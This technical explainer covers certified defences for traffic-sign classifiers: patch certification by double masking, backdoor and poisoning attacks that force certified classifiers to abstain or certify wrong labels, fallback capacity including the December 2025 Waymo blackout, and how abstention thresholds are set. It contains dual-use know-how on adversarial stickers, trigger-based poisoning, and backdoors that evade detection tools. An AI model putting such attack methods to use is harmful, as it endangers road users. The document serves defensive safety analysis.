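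Recovery is harder than detection with any method. Suppose two signs with different labels differ only in areas that two patches could cover. An attacker can put one patch on the first sign and the other on the second so that the two pictures become identical. The classifier can give that picture only one label, so it cannot guarantee recovery for both signs. Detection has this conflict only when a single patch can turn one sign into the other. If a patch can turn "30" into "80", the classifier must either abstain on that genuine 80 sign or give up its detection guarantee for the 30 sign.

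### Double masking, step by step

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a recovery method that works with any image classifier. The method covers the patch without first locating it. For a 32 by 32 crop and a 5 by 5 pixel patch, it runs as follows.

1. Prepare 36 square masks of 9 by 9 pixels in a six-by-six grid, at most five pixels apart. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. In general, the mask must be at least as wide as the patch plus the spacing minus one, here 5 + 5 − 1 = 9.
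2. Classify 36 copies of the crop, each with one mask blacked out. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all these two-mask copies keep the minority label, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose the classifier would read the unaltered stop sign correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker adds a patch. One of the 36 masks covers the patch, so that copy still gets the label "stop", and the labels cannot all agree on a wrong answer. If the patch makes "give way" the majority label, "stop" is a minority label and passes step 3, because the first mask already covers the patch and the classifier reads the sign correctly under any second mask. A wrong minority label fails step 3, because one of the second masks covers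 the patch and the classifier then reads "stop". The method therefore returns "stop" in every case.

To certify a test image, developers check every pair of the 36 masks, including each mask paired with itself. The classifier must label all 36 × 37/2 = 666 masked copies correctly. This certification is done offline because it requires the true label and an unaltered image. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual images in use. Double masking always returns a label, and its output does not show whether the sign would have passed the check.

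A car could get a run-time guarantee by computing all 666 labels for the crop it receives and abstaining unless they agree. If one patch is present, some mask covers it, and every pair that includes this mask gives the same label as it would on the unaltered crop. Steps 2 to 4 then imply that double masking would have returned the accepted label for the unaltered crop too. As with the acceptance rule for distances, that label may still be wrong. *MRCert* (2026) also addresses certification for inputs that already contain a patch.

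Double masking's computing time is an obstacle. On ImageNet, it took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time. Using the fewest masks that Xiang and colleagues tried cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

### Clean and certified accuracy

Against a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, the best version of PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% and a clean accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 84.8% clean for the same network without the defence. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 59.0% for a 3% patch and 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture. The 5% sticker in the calculation above is between these two sizes, but the figures apply only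 if it is square.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% for the 2% patch, 13.4 points higher, with only one round of masking. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them cover any patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

This rule appears to have a gap. If a patch leaves "stop" as the label on one of the copies where it is still visible and changes the label to "give way" on the rest of those copies, "stop" has k + 1 votes instead of k, so the method returns the majority label, "give way". The argument about two patches also suggests a gap, because a classifier can label two signs correctly with any one mask applied even though two patches would make the signs identical. An assessor should find out how the certification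 procedure excludes such cases before relying on the 75.5%.

Detection methods have somewhat higher figures than PatchCleanser. *PatchCensor* (2021) reports 81.8% clean accuracy and 67.1% certified accuracy for a 32-by-32-pixel patch, also about 2% of the image. The method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) correctly classified and certified 70.1% of images with one network and 73.6% with another, compared with 64.9% and 57.8% for the best other method tested.

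Part of this advantage comes from abstaining more often. Xiang and colleagues ran an earlier detection method, Minority Reports, with the same masks as their own method. Its certified accuracy reached 74.3%, but fell to about 60%, no better than double masking, when they tuned it to a clean accuracy of about 84%. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also notes that detection methods often use the fallback.

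### Masks and traffic signs

Results on photographs of animals and objects do not carry over directly to traffic signs, because a missing square can remove the digits a speed limit sign needs but still leave a dog recognisable. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied double masking to 2,000 German sign images, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, certified accuracy was 1.7% for a small network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50.

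The small network's error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit images passed the check. Detection would not have avoided the problem, because a car that abstained whenever the 36 one-mask labels disagreed would have classified at most about 41% of the unaltered signs correctly.

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out that certified accuracy here depends on classifying masked images correctly. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the masks, with extra weight on the centre. The proof still holds because it does not depend on how the classifier was trained.

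| ResNet-50 with double masking | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| Training with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

Without the defence, the normally trained network had 99.2% clean accuracy and 76.6% under attack, so double masking with normal training slightly worsened the results. The comparison exaggerates the improvement over the original method, because Xiang and colleagues had also trained their networks on partly covered pictures. The attack was also weak, because it targeted the undefended network at a random position. An attack designed for the defence could reduce the 85.7% accuracy, though not below the certified 60.0%. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and tested only digital patches.

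For the car's sign classifier, 60% would mean that an attacker with one small sticker cannot cause a misreading on six signs in ten. The proof fails for the other four.

### Does an ℓp certificate still have a use?

Mangal and colleagues hold that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement, and the sticker is a hard test of that view. They give three reasons to care about ℓp robustness: it is the foundation for other kinds of robustness, no one can formally define when two pictures mean the same thing, and it brings other desirable properties. They also argue that a model that is not robust cannot be relying on the features people would consider appropriate.

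A classifier can have an ℓ2 certificate without a guarantee against stickers, or the reverse. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 gives almost no information about a change of size 43, as in the sticker example. Double masking gives no guarantee against a faint pattern over the whole crop, because every mask leaves most of the pattern visible. The example therefore counts against "bedrock" if the word means that one guarantee supports the other. "Bedrock" is more accurate as a description of the research. The first patch certificates used interval bounds, and another early method adapted smoothing, both of which came from work on ℓp changes, although masking, the basis of PatchCleanser, did not come from that work.

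There are alternatives to ℓp distances, even though no one has a formal definition of similar meaning. A patch certificate needs no such definition, because it describes what an attacker can reach. Cullen and colleagues note that ℓp budgets are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images either.

Whether small ℓp changes belong in the minimum depends on the attacker. Someone with access to the car's image data could add a faint pattern to every pixel, but someone at the roadside cannot alter the background, and the camera may not pick up faint changes to the sign. The nearest physical equivalent is the faint poster of 2017, which covered the whole sign and so would fall outside a certificate for a small patch. It would probably exceed the ℓ2 budget too. For example, if such a poster filled half of the 224 by 224 image and changed each value there by 0.05, the ℓ2 size of the change would be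 about 14, or 27 times the radius of 0.5.

The requirement is most convincing as a way to rule out classifiers, because failing it is a good reason to distrust a classifier, whoever the attacker is. An assurance case that mentions vandalised signs also needs a patch certificate or physical tests, because meeting the requirement is not evidence of robustness to stickers.

### What patch certificates leave out

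The black and white stickers of 2017 were several separate pieces, so a certificate for one small patch would not have covered them. Xiang and colleagues extended their method to two patches by using masks in pairs, which means certification must cover every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, that is 82,251 combinations, compared with 666 for one patch. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. *PatchCURE* (2023), a later and faster method, also provides some certified robustness against two patches.

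The guarantee also depends on the sticker's shape and size. Allowing any rectangle that covers up to 1% of the picture, including long thin strips, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. If the real sticker is larger than the developers assumed, the proof no longer applies. Developers can assume a larger patch to be safe, but this lowers certified accuracy.

Each certificate also starts from one unaltered crop, taken in one light and from one position. The same sign at dusk, or from ten metres further away, gives a different image that needs its own 666 checks. A certified accuracy of 60% on single images therefore does not measure the share of approaches on which the car reads the sign correctly throughout. Wang and colleagues cite work that attacked traffic signs by changing the light on them, using shadows and reflected infrared laser light, neither of which has to stay within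 a small square. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that uses a dotted sticker on the camera, which can affect many signs without anyone touching them.

Appearing attacks fall outside the guarantee for another reason. When someone puts up a poster where there is no sign, there is no original label for the certificate to preserve.

Hiding attacks are the largest omission because they act before the classifier runs. If the detector never draws a box around the stop sign, the classifier receives no crop, so it can neither mislabel the sign nor abstain. Without an abstention, the car does not switch to its fallback and continues as if there were no sign.

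## Attacks that force abstention, and the capacity of the fallback

A hiding attack keeps the car from switching to its fallback, while an availability attack forces it to switch by making the classifier abstain. A classifier that always returns a label cannot be made to abstain, so adding a reject option introduces this risk even though it removes another.

### Backdoors that remove the certificate

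Lorenz and colleagues trained classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular mark, called the trigger. The classifiers did well in ordinary tests but lost most of their certificates when the trigger appeared in the picture. Earlier backdoors usually made a classifier return a label the attacker chose. This one makes a car that certifies each crop abstain on most signs that carry the trigger, because it finds no certificate for them.

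The attacker might be a dishonest supplier who trains the classifier and sells it to the car maker (a direct attack). An attacker with less access might only slip some images into the car maker's training set (an indirect attack), which is plausible if the developers collect pictures from the web. In both cases, the attacker later has to put the trigger in front of the camera. The trigger in the experiments was a small white square in one corner of a digital image. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work that used stickers on real signs as triggers, but they did not test physical triggers.

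The table gives the share of test images that had a certificate. The budgets are ℓ∞ distances, so 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness steps. In the indirect attacks, the attacker added one poisoned image for every hundred clean ones. "Certified training" means training that limits the worst-case loss.

| Classifier | Attack | Budget | Certified, no trigger | Certified, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
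| Handwritten digits, certified training | Direct | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | Indirect, 1% | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Handwritten digits, certified training | Indirect, 1% | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| German traffic signs, certified training | Indirect, 1% | 0.005 | 82.2% | 40.8% |
| German traffic signs, certified training | Indirect, 1% | 0.01 | 73.5% | 32.2% |

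A test engineer would see nothing unusual in the last row, because an unpoisoned sign classifier had certificates for 73.4% of the images at the same budget and an accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 89.1% for the poisoned one. But the trigger raised the poisoned classifier's abstention rate from 26.5% to 67.8%. With ordinary training, the poison had a more visible effect on clean signs. It lowered their certified share from 46.7% to 38.4% at a budget of 0.005, though only a developer who had also trained a classifier on clean data could notice the drop.

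According to the abstract, 1% poisoning causes a fall of up to 95 percentage points, but the detailed results show a fall that large only for the direct attack in the first row. For 1% poisoning, the largest fall is 77 points in the main results and about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%, in a separate test. That test used ordinary training and a budget of 0.02, for which the main results give 15.6% instead of 3.5%.

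In the published version of the work, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2023) report that 1% poisoning can make the model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. How much such a figure matters depends on how often the model abstained before the attack. In the earlier version, poisoning removed every certificate from one set of triggered digits at a budget of 0.04, but a clean classifier had certified only 34% of them.

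Poisoning can also lead to certificates for wrong labels, which are worse for a car than abstentions. At a budget of 0.05, a poisoned digit classifier with certified training kept its certificates on 93.6% of the triggered images, so the attack failed as an availability attack. However, five such networks, one for each budget, averaged only 8.8% accuracy on triggered images. Even if all the correct answers had come from the 0.05 network, it would have been right on only 44% of the images, so more than half of its certificates were for wrong labels. Lorenz and colleagues regard the loss of accuracy as unimportant for their attack, but a car would accept those labels. The acceptance rule does not prevent this, because the white square changes some pixels by far more than the budget.

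They also tried three existing defences. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the network. After it removed three quarters of the neurons in one layer of a digit classifier, 38.0% of the triggered images had certificates, up from 15.6% but far below the 90.8% for clean images. The other two, Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection, missed the backdoor because they look for signs that the network favours one particular label, and this backdoor doesn't favour any.

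### Forcing abstention without access to training

An attacker can also force an unpoisoned classifier to abstain. In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino et al. (2022) showed that changes within the budget can make certified networks reject images they could have classified correctly. They argue that any defence that checks for stability around the received image is over-cautious, because some images fail the check even though their label is unchanged. A certified radius of 2ε on the clean image rules out this attack if the certifier meets the condition given earlier.

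An attacker can force a smoothed classifier to abstain even if the car requires no minimum radius. In the earlier example, an attack within the budget lowered the share of votes for "stop" from 71.4% to 61.1%. With 100 noisy copies and votes for only two labels, the prediction procedure would then answer about 13% of the time instead of 86%.

Cullen and colleagues worry that certification may itself weaken security. Attacks that force abstention add to this concern, and they work even if the certificates stay secret.

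Researchers have since tried to extend certificates to the training data. *FullCert* (2024) presents a method that covers attacks on the training images and the input together. It bounds the behaviour of every model that could result from small ℓ∞ changes to the training set. The poisoning described above adds new images with a visible mark, so a certificate limited to small changes does not appear to cover it.

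### What abstention costs the whole system

Lorenz and colleagues use two formulas for a system with a fallback. Let a be the abstention rate, u the utility (here, the share of signs after which the car adopts the right speed limit) and c the cost of handling one sign:

u_total = (1 − a)·u_model + a·u_fallback

c_total = c_model + a·c_fallback

The cost formula has no factor of 1 − a because the classifier runs on every sign, including those it passes to the fallback.

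Suppose that a rises from 2% to 80%. The direct attack on the digit classifier had a similar effect at a budget of 0.02, raising abstention from 2.9% to 85.4%. The other numbers in this example are invented. The car adopts the right limit for 99% of the signs the classifier answers and 90% of those the car looks up in a map. If the car asks a remote helper instead, each request takes 20 seconds of the helper's time, while the classifier needs 0.01 seconds per sign.

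| Abstention rate | Right limit, with the map as fallback | Average time per sign, with remote help as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.8% | 0.41 seconds |
| 80% | 91.8% | 16.0 seconds |

With the map as the fallback, wrong limits rise from about 12 to 82 per 1,000 signs. With remote help as the fallback, the average time per sign is 39 times as long.

Requests can arrive faster than people can answer them, and an average cost does not show what happens then. Suppose 500 cars each meet 60 signs an hour and share ten remote helpers, who can answer 1,800 requests an hour in total. At an abstention rate of 2%, the cars send 600 requests an hour. The helpers reach their limit at 6%. At 80%, the cars would send 24,000 requests an hour if they kept moving. If each car instead waits for its answer, the fleet passes only 2,250 signs an hour instead of 30,000. Each request then takes about 15 minutes,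 and about 460 of the 500 cars are waiting at any moment. Answering 24,000 requests an hour would take 134 helpers, compared with 4 at the 2% rate.

The utility formula can also give too high a value, because it treats u_fallback as fixed while an attacker can choose which signs the fallback receives. Suppose the attacker marks only signs at roadworks where the map is wrong, and this raises the abstention rate from 2% to 3%. With u_fallback still at 90%, the formula gives about 13 wrong limits in 1,000. The true number would be about 22, because the map is wrong for every extra sign.

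### Five fallbacks for a sign classifier

| Fallback | Cost | Can the same attack reach it? | When it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit from the map | Keeping the map up to date | The trigger cannot alter the map, but the attacker can pick places where it is wrong | Roadworks and recently changed limits |
| Last confirmed sign | Almost nothing | Yes, since abstaining on a new sign leaves the old limit in force | Where the limit falls, or the new sign is a stop sign |
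| Slowing down | Travel time | Yes, the attack causes the slowing | Fast roads with traffic close behind |
| Stopping | Travel time, a blocked lane, sometimes recovery of the car | Yes, a stopped car may be the attacker's aim | Junctions, motorways and emergency routes |
| Remote help | Staff and a data connection | A sticker need not mislead a person, but the requests can overwhelm the staff | Where the car has to wait in traffic, or the connection fails |

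Relying on the last confirmed sign can defeat the purpose of abstaining. For example, an attacker could put a trigger on a 30 mph sign where a 60 mph road enters a village. The classifier would abstain as designed, and the car would drive through the village at 60 mph, just as if the attacker had hidden the sign. Taking the lower of the map limit and the last confirmed limit would prevent this where the map is right. At roadworks with a temporary limit, both could still be too high, so the car would also have to slow down.

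Lorenz and colleagues distinguish fallbacks that reduce the quality of the answer from those that reduce availability. Relying on the map or the last sign keeps the car moving but may supply the wrong speed limit. Stopping or using remote help avoids acting on a wrong limit but may take the car out of service. Slowing down carries some of both risks.

They also mention running a simpler but more robust model, or a more precise certifier, when the main one fails. A second model would have to be trained on different data, or the same poisoned images could give it the same backdoor. A more precise certifier would need extra time between frames and could help only where the classifier's answer is actually stable.

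### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Remote help ran short when many driverless taxis asked for it at about the same time, although this was not an attack on a classifier.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the day, its taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A sharp rise in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution during its early deployment, and says it worked in smaller outages.

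Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area. They had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above the usual volume, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

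The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total does not measure the backlog. Neither account gives the number of remote workers, their response times or the share of dark signals at which the cars asked for help, so *a* cannot be calculated for that day. The load on remote workers depends on the number of doubtful situations as well as on *a*, so even cars that seldom ask for help can overwhelm them if thousands of signals go dark together.

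Stopping also created hazards. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco's transport agency describes more serious effects in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and that emergency dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, most of it on hold. In its own filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move, but does not comment on how the outage affected emergency services more widely.

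At a later hearing, described in SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers to the same surge in requests. The hotline for getting stalled cars moved was therefore slow when stalled cars were most common. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker may then have to free one car before another can move, so each request could take longer as the queue grows.

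Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests from there. Sending fewer requests would be dangerous during an attack on a sign classifier, because if the car accepted uncertified labels whenever abstentions became frequent, an attacker could disable the certificate requirement by forcing repeated abstentions.

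### How large the fallback has to be

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because an attacker can trigger it consistently. The abstention rate on clean images is a poor guide to that load. In the earlier count of 10,000 signs, an attacker within the budget could raise abstentions from 3,000 to 5,000, so the developers would have to plan for the fallback to handle at least 50% of signs.

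That limit of 50% comes from the certificates at 2ε, which do not cover a sticker or backdoor trigger that exceeds the budget. Lorenz and colleagues call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. Without such a guarantee for stickers, the only safe assumption is that the system abstains on 100% of marked signs. With a = 1, the utility formula reduces to u_fallback, so any safety claim about the car on those signs must hold for the fallback alone.

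The developers also have to apply the worst-case rate to the right group of signs. One sticker at a busy junction hardly changes the abstention rate of a whole fleet, yet it could make every passing car abstain. A map or a rule for slowing down can cope with this because each car has its own copy and doesn't have to queue. Remote helpers are shared, so the operator has to plan for all the cars that might ask for help at once. In the example of 500 cars, an abstention rate of 100% would require 167 helpers. An operator who cannot provide that many needs cars that can reach a safe place without waiting for an answer. A developer can test this before deployment by making the classifier abstain on every sign along a trial route.

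## Choosing the threshold and reporting abstention rates

How often a car needs its fallback depends partly on the attacker and partly on a threshold the developers choose. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tested a system with two such thresholds on camera images and on LiDAR data, which record the shapes of objects as points measured by laser. The same method abstained on 13.5% of the inputs in one test and 63.4% in another.

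### Two thresholds in one system

The first threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels instead of a single one. The developers run the network on labelled calibration images and give each image the score −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the true label. If they have 999 calibration images and want the set to include the true label at least 90% of the time, they set the threshold at the 900th lowest score. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the set contains that label at least 90% of the time.

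Suppose the threshold is 2.3, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.10. If the network assigns "30 mph" a probability of 0.55 and "80 mph" 0.35, the set contains both, and the car cannot act on it. The second threshold therefore determines whether the system answers. If that threshold is 0.5, a label needs a probability of at least 0.61, so the car would abstain.

Kumar and colleagues choose the second threshold to maximise

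(share of unreliable predictions rejected) − (share of reliable predictions rejected).

This formula implicitly sets how much each kind of error counts. If 5% of predictions are unreliable, accepting one of them counts as much as 19 needless abstentions. A safety analysis could easily give a different ratio.

The published equations also compute the calibration scores from the true label, which isn't available to the car on the road. The car has to use the network's predicted label, which scores lower than the true label whenever the prediction is wrong. A threshold tuned on true-label scores would therefore catch fewer errors on the road than in calibration.

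The researchers simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity. The table shows how often the system abstained.

| Data | Mild disturbance | Highest rates reported |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 27% (motion blur), 26% (fog) | Motion blur 58%, fog 51%, snow 45%, rain 38% |
| ImageNet | About 50% | Rain 63.4%, snow 62.0%, motion blur 61.7% |
| ModelNet40 (three-dimensional shapes, 40 classes) | 13.5% to 14.5% | Rain 46.0%, fog and snow about 24.5% |

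The abstract describes a rise from 13.5% to 63.4% as conditions worsen, but no single dataset showed such a rise. The lower figure is for ModelNet40 and the higher one is for ImageNet.

Kumar and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of images whose true label is in the prediction set, not for the share that the system answers. For CIFAR-100 under motion blur, coverage fell from 92.3% to 77.2%, below the 90% target. The coverage guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and the heavily blurred ones evidently did not.

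These are benchmark images under simulated weather, with no attacker and no driving data, so readers cannot use them to predict how often a car would abstain on real or altered signs. Kumar and colleagues also do not report selective error, so readers cannot tell how many mistakes were prevented at the 58% abstention rate.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Chow's rule, the oldest approach, sets the threshold using the penalties for abstaining and for being wrong. Suppose the penalty is 1 for abstaining, 1,000 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the top label is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1,000 × (1 − p). This is 10 at p = 0.99, so the car should abstain, and 0.5 at p = 0.9995, so it should answer. The threshold is p = 0.999, where answering and abstaining have the same average penalty.

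*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that a classifier with any number of classes should abstain if the highest class probability is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. The value of c can vary between inputs. If the map is unreliable at roadworks, an abstention there might cost 50 units, compared with 1,000 for an error, and the threshold would fall to 0.95.

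The car only needs to determine whether p is above the threshold, not estimate p exactly, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Even this is hard to do from a network's own confidence. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 98.1% on a set of images where its accuracy was 92.4%. A reported confidence of 0.999 could therefore come with an error risk much higher than one in 1,000.

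*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are bad and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Separate thresholds are also useful in a car, where an answer of "80" should require more confidence than an answer of "30" because reading a 30 sign as "80" is usually more dangerous than the reverse.

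When the threshold is high, a small increase can also cause much more abstention. Al Makdah and colleagues found that raising a handwritten-digit classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 expanded the abstention region from nothing to a tenth of the input space, and raising it further to 1 expanded the region to the whole space.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that choose the thresholds from measured error rates instead of exact probabilities. One of them, by Pietraszek, minimises the total cost while keeping the abstention rate below a cap. This would suit a fallback with limited capacity, but if the abstention rate is measured on ordinary signs, an attacker could still push it above the cap.

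All these methods require someone to estimate the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider this very difficult in many applications, such as disengaging an autopilot. They let the developer specify a maximum selective error instead.

### Setting it by a bound on selective error

In this approach, the developers count the accepted answers in a labelled sample, m, and the errors among them, k. The upper bound on selective error is the rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability only δ. With no errors, this gives

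(1 − b)ᵐ = δ.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and b is about 3/m. If the classifier makes no errors on 1,000 accepted signs, the developers can claim a selective error of at most 0.3%, not zero. Even a few errors raise the required sample considerably:

| Selective error to be shown, at 95% confidence | Accepted signs needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
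| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

(The counts are rounded.) Only accepted signs count. At 70% coverage, a developer needs about 4,300 labelled signs to obtain 3,000 accepted ones.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to CIFAR-10 with a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence. They chose the threshold on about 5,000 images and tested it on another 5,000. The classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong, which is below the reported upper bound of 0.99%.

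The reported bound of 0.99% does not follow from the paper's formula. The classifier accepted about 3,900 of the images used to choose the threshold and made 31 errors on them. At the stated confidence of 99.9%, and with the paper's allowance for the 13 thresholds its search could try, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. A bound of 0.99% corresponds to a confidence closer to 90%. The low error on the test images is still useful evidence, but it doesn't justify the reported bound. An assessor can check the bound only because the paper also gives the coverage and error on the images used to choose the threshold.

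In Gogulapati's experiment, a smaller calibration sample reduced coverage, the share of images the classifier answered. The experiment used one training run on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The network's plain accuracy was 92.92%, and the target selective error was 5%. With 1,000 calibration images, the best rule accepted 846 and made 15 errors, which gave an upper bound of 4.03% on selective error. On the test set, it answered 84.8% of the images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. With 250 calibration images, coverage fell to 70.8%.

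The bounds had to hold for all 315 rules in the comparison at once, which made the test stricter. A rule needed at least 171 accepted images with no errors, or about 220 with one error. With 250 images, two of the five confidence scores met neither condition at any threshold. Both used the distance between an image's internal features and those typical of its class. A system using either score would have certified nothing and abstained on every image.

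### Why the test data cannot also choose the threshold

The 3/m rule assumes that the developers fixed the threshold before they saw the labels. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) uses the term "naive rule" for loosening the threshold until the error on the test data just reaches the target, and notes that this rule carries no guarantee. If the observed error is exactly 1%, the true error may well be higher.

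Applying the binomial formula after the search does not correct for having chosen the best of several rules. Suppose a developer compares 20 rules, each with a true selective error of 0.4%, and each rule accepts 1,000 test signs (invented figures). A given rule has a 1.8% chance of making no errors, which would lead the developer to claim, wrongly, that its selective error is at most 0.3%. If the rules' results are independent, there is a 31% chance that at least one rule makes no errors, and the developer would choose that rule and report the bound with "95% confidence". Different thresholds on the same score accept many of the same signs, so their results are not independent and the chance is below 31%, but the stated confidence is still unjustified.

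One remedy is to list the candidate rules in advance and divide the allowed 5% equally among them. With 20 rules, each gets 0.25%, and no errors in 1,000 accepted signs then gives a bound of 0.6%. With 315 rules, the bound is about 0.9%. Because the bound grows slowly as rules are added, developers can try many, provided that they count them all. Another remedy is to choose the threshold on one dataset and calculate the bound on a fresh one, so that the 3/m rule applies again.

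*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds selective error using the stability of the threshold, meaning how little the threshold depends on individual calibration examples.

Information about the test set can also influence a design indirectly, for example when engineers retrain the network after seeing which signs it missed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends restricting developers' access to the validation data. The paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

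### Setting it by the radius that a security analysis demands

A bound on selective error applies to signs drawn at random from the roads, not to signs chosen and altered by an attacker. The rule that the certified radius must reach ε protects against alterations. The value of ε has to come from an analysis of who could alter the picture and by how much, not from test data.

If the analysis finds that an attacker can change every value in the crop by one brightness step, the budget of 0.141 is too small. The radius then has to be √3,072/255, or about 0.217. For a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5, this raises the required lower bound on the vote share from 61.1% to 66.8%.

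A larger radius means more abstentions. A car using the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Zargarbashi and colleagues would abstain on 30% of unaltered images at a radius of 0.14 and 45% at 0.5. If the fallback cannot handle 45% of images, the developers can look for a better classifier or certifier, but they cannot lower ε without weakening the claim about the attacker.

Al Makdah and colleagues set a limit on clean error, with abstentions counted as errors, and look for the abstention region that minimises error under attack. When each input is a single number, they prove that the best region brings clean error exactly up to the limit. But finding that region requires the probability distribution of the attacked inputs, which a developer is unlikely to know.

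A car may accept a sign's classification only if it meets both a confidence threshold and a minimum radius. The developers then have to calculate the selective-error bound on the signs that pass both tests. Suppose the confidence threshold accepts 900 signs, 9 of them wrongly labelled. If the radius requirement removes 300 correctly labelled signs and no wrongly labelled ones, selective error rises from 1% to 1.5%, even though the car abstains more often.

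### From frames to encounters

The rates so far are for single images, but a car's camera captures each sign in many successive frames. Suppose the classifier abstains on 10% of frames and a sign appears in 30 of them, about one second of video. If classifying one frame is enough, the fallback is needed only when the classifier abstains on all 30. If abstentions are independent across frames, the probability of this is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If they are fully correlated, so that the classifier abstains on all the frames or none, the probability is 10%.

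Real frames are somewhere in between. For example, low sun might make the classifier abstain on every frame in 8% of encounters, and it might abstain independently on 2.2% of frames in the other 92%. The overall rate is still about 10% of frames, but the car gets no answer in 8% of encounters. The per-frame rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

The car's decision rule matters just as much. If a single abstention triggers the fallback, independent frames are the worse case, because 96% of encounters would contain at least one abstention. The same is true of wrong answers if a single wrong label is enough to change the car's speed. At an error rate of 0.1% per frame, 3% of encounters would contain an error if frames were independent, but only 0.1% would if they were fully correlated.

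Correlation also affects the sample size. In the examples of Werling and colleagues, each trial is an encounter, such as one meeting with a pedestrian. They estimate the failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives about 0.1% for no failures in 1,000 encounters. This is an average estimate, and the 95% upper bound is 0.3%. If a developer counted 30 frames from each encounter as 30,000 separate trials, the bound would appear to fall to 0.01%, even though the number of encounters had not changed.

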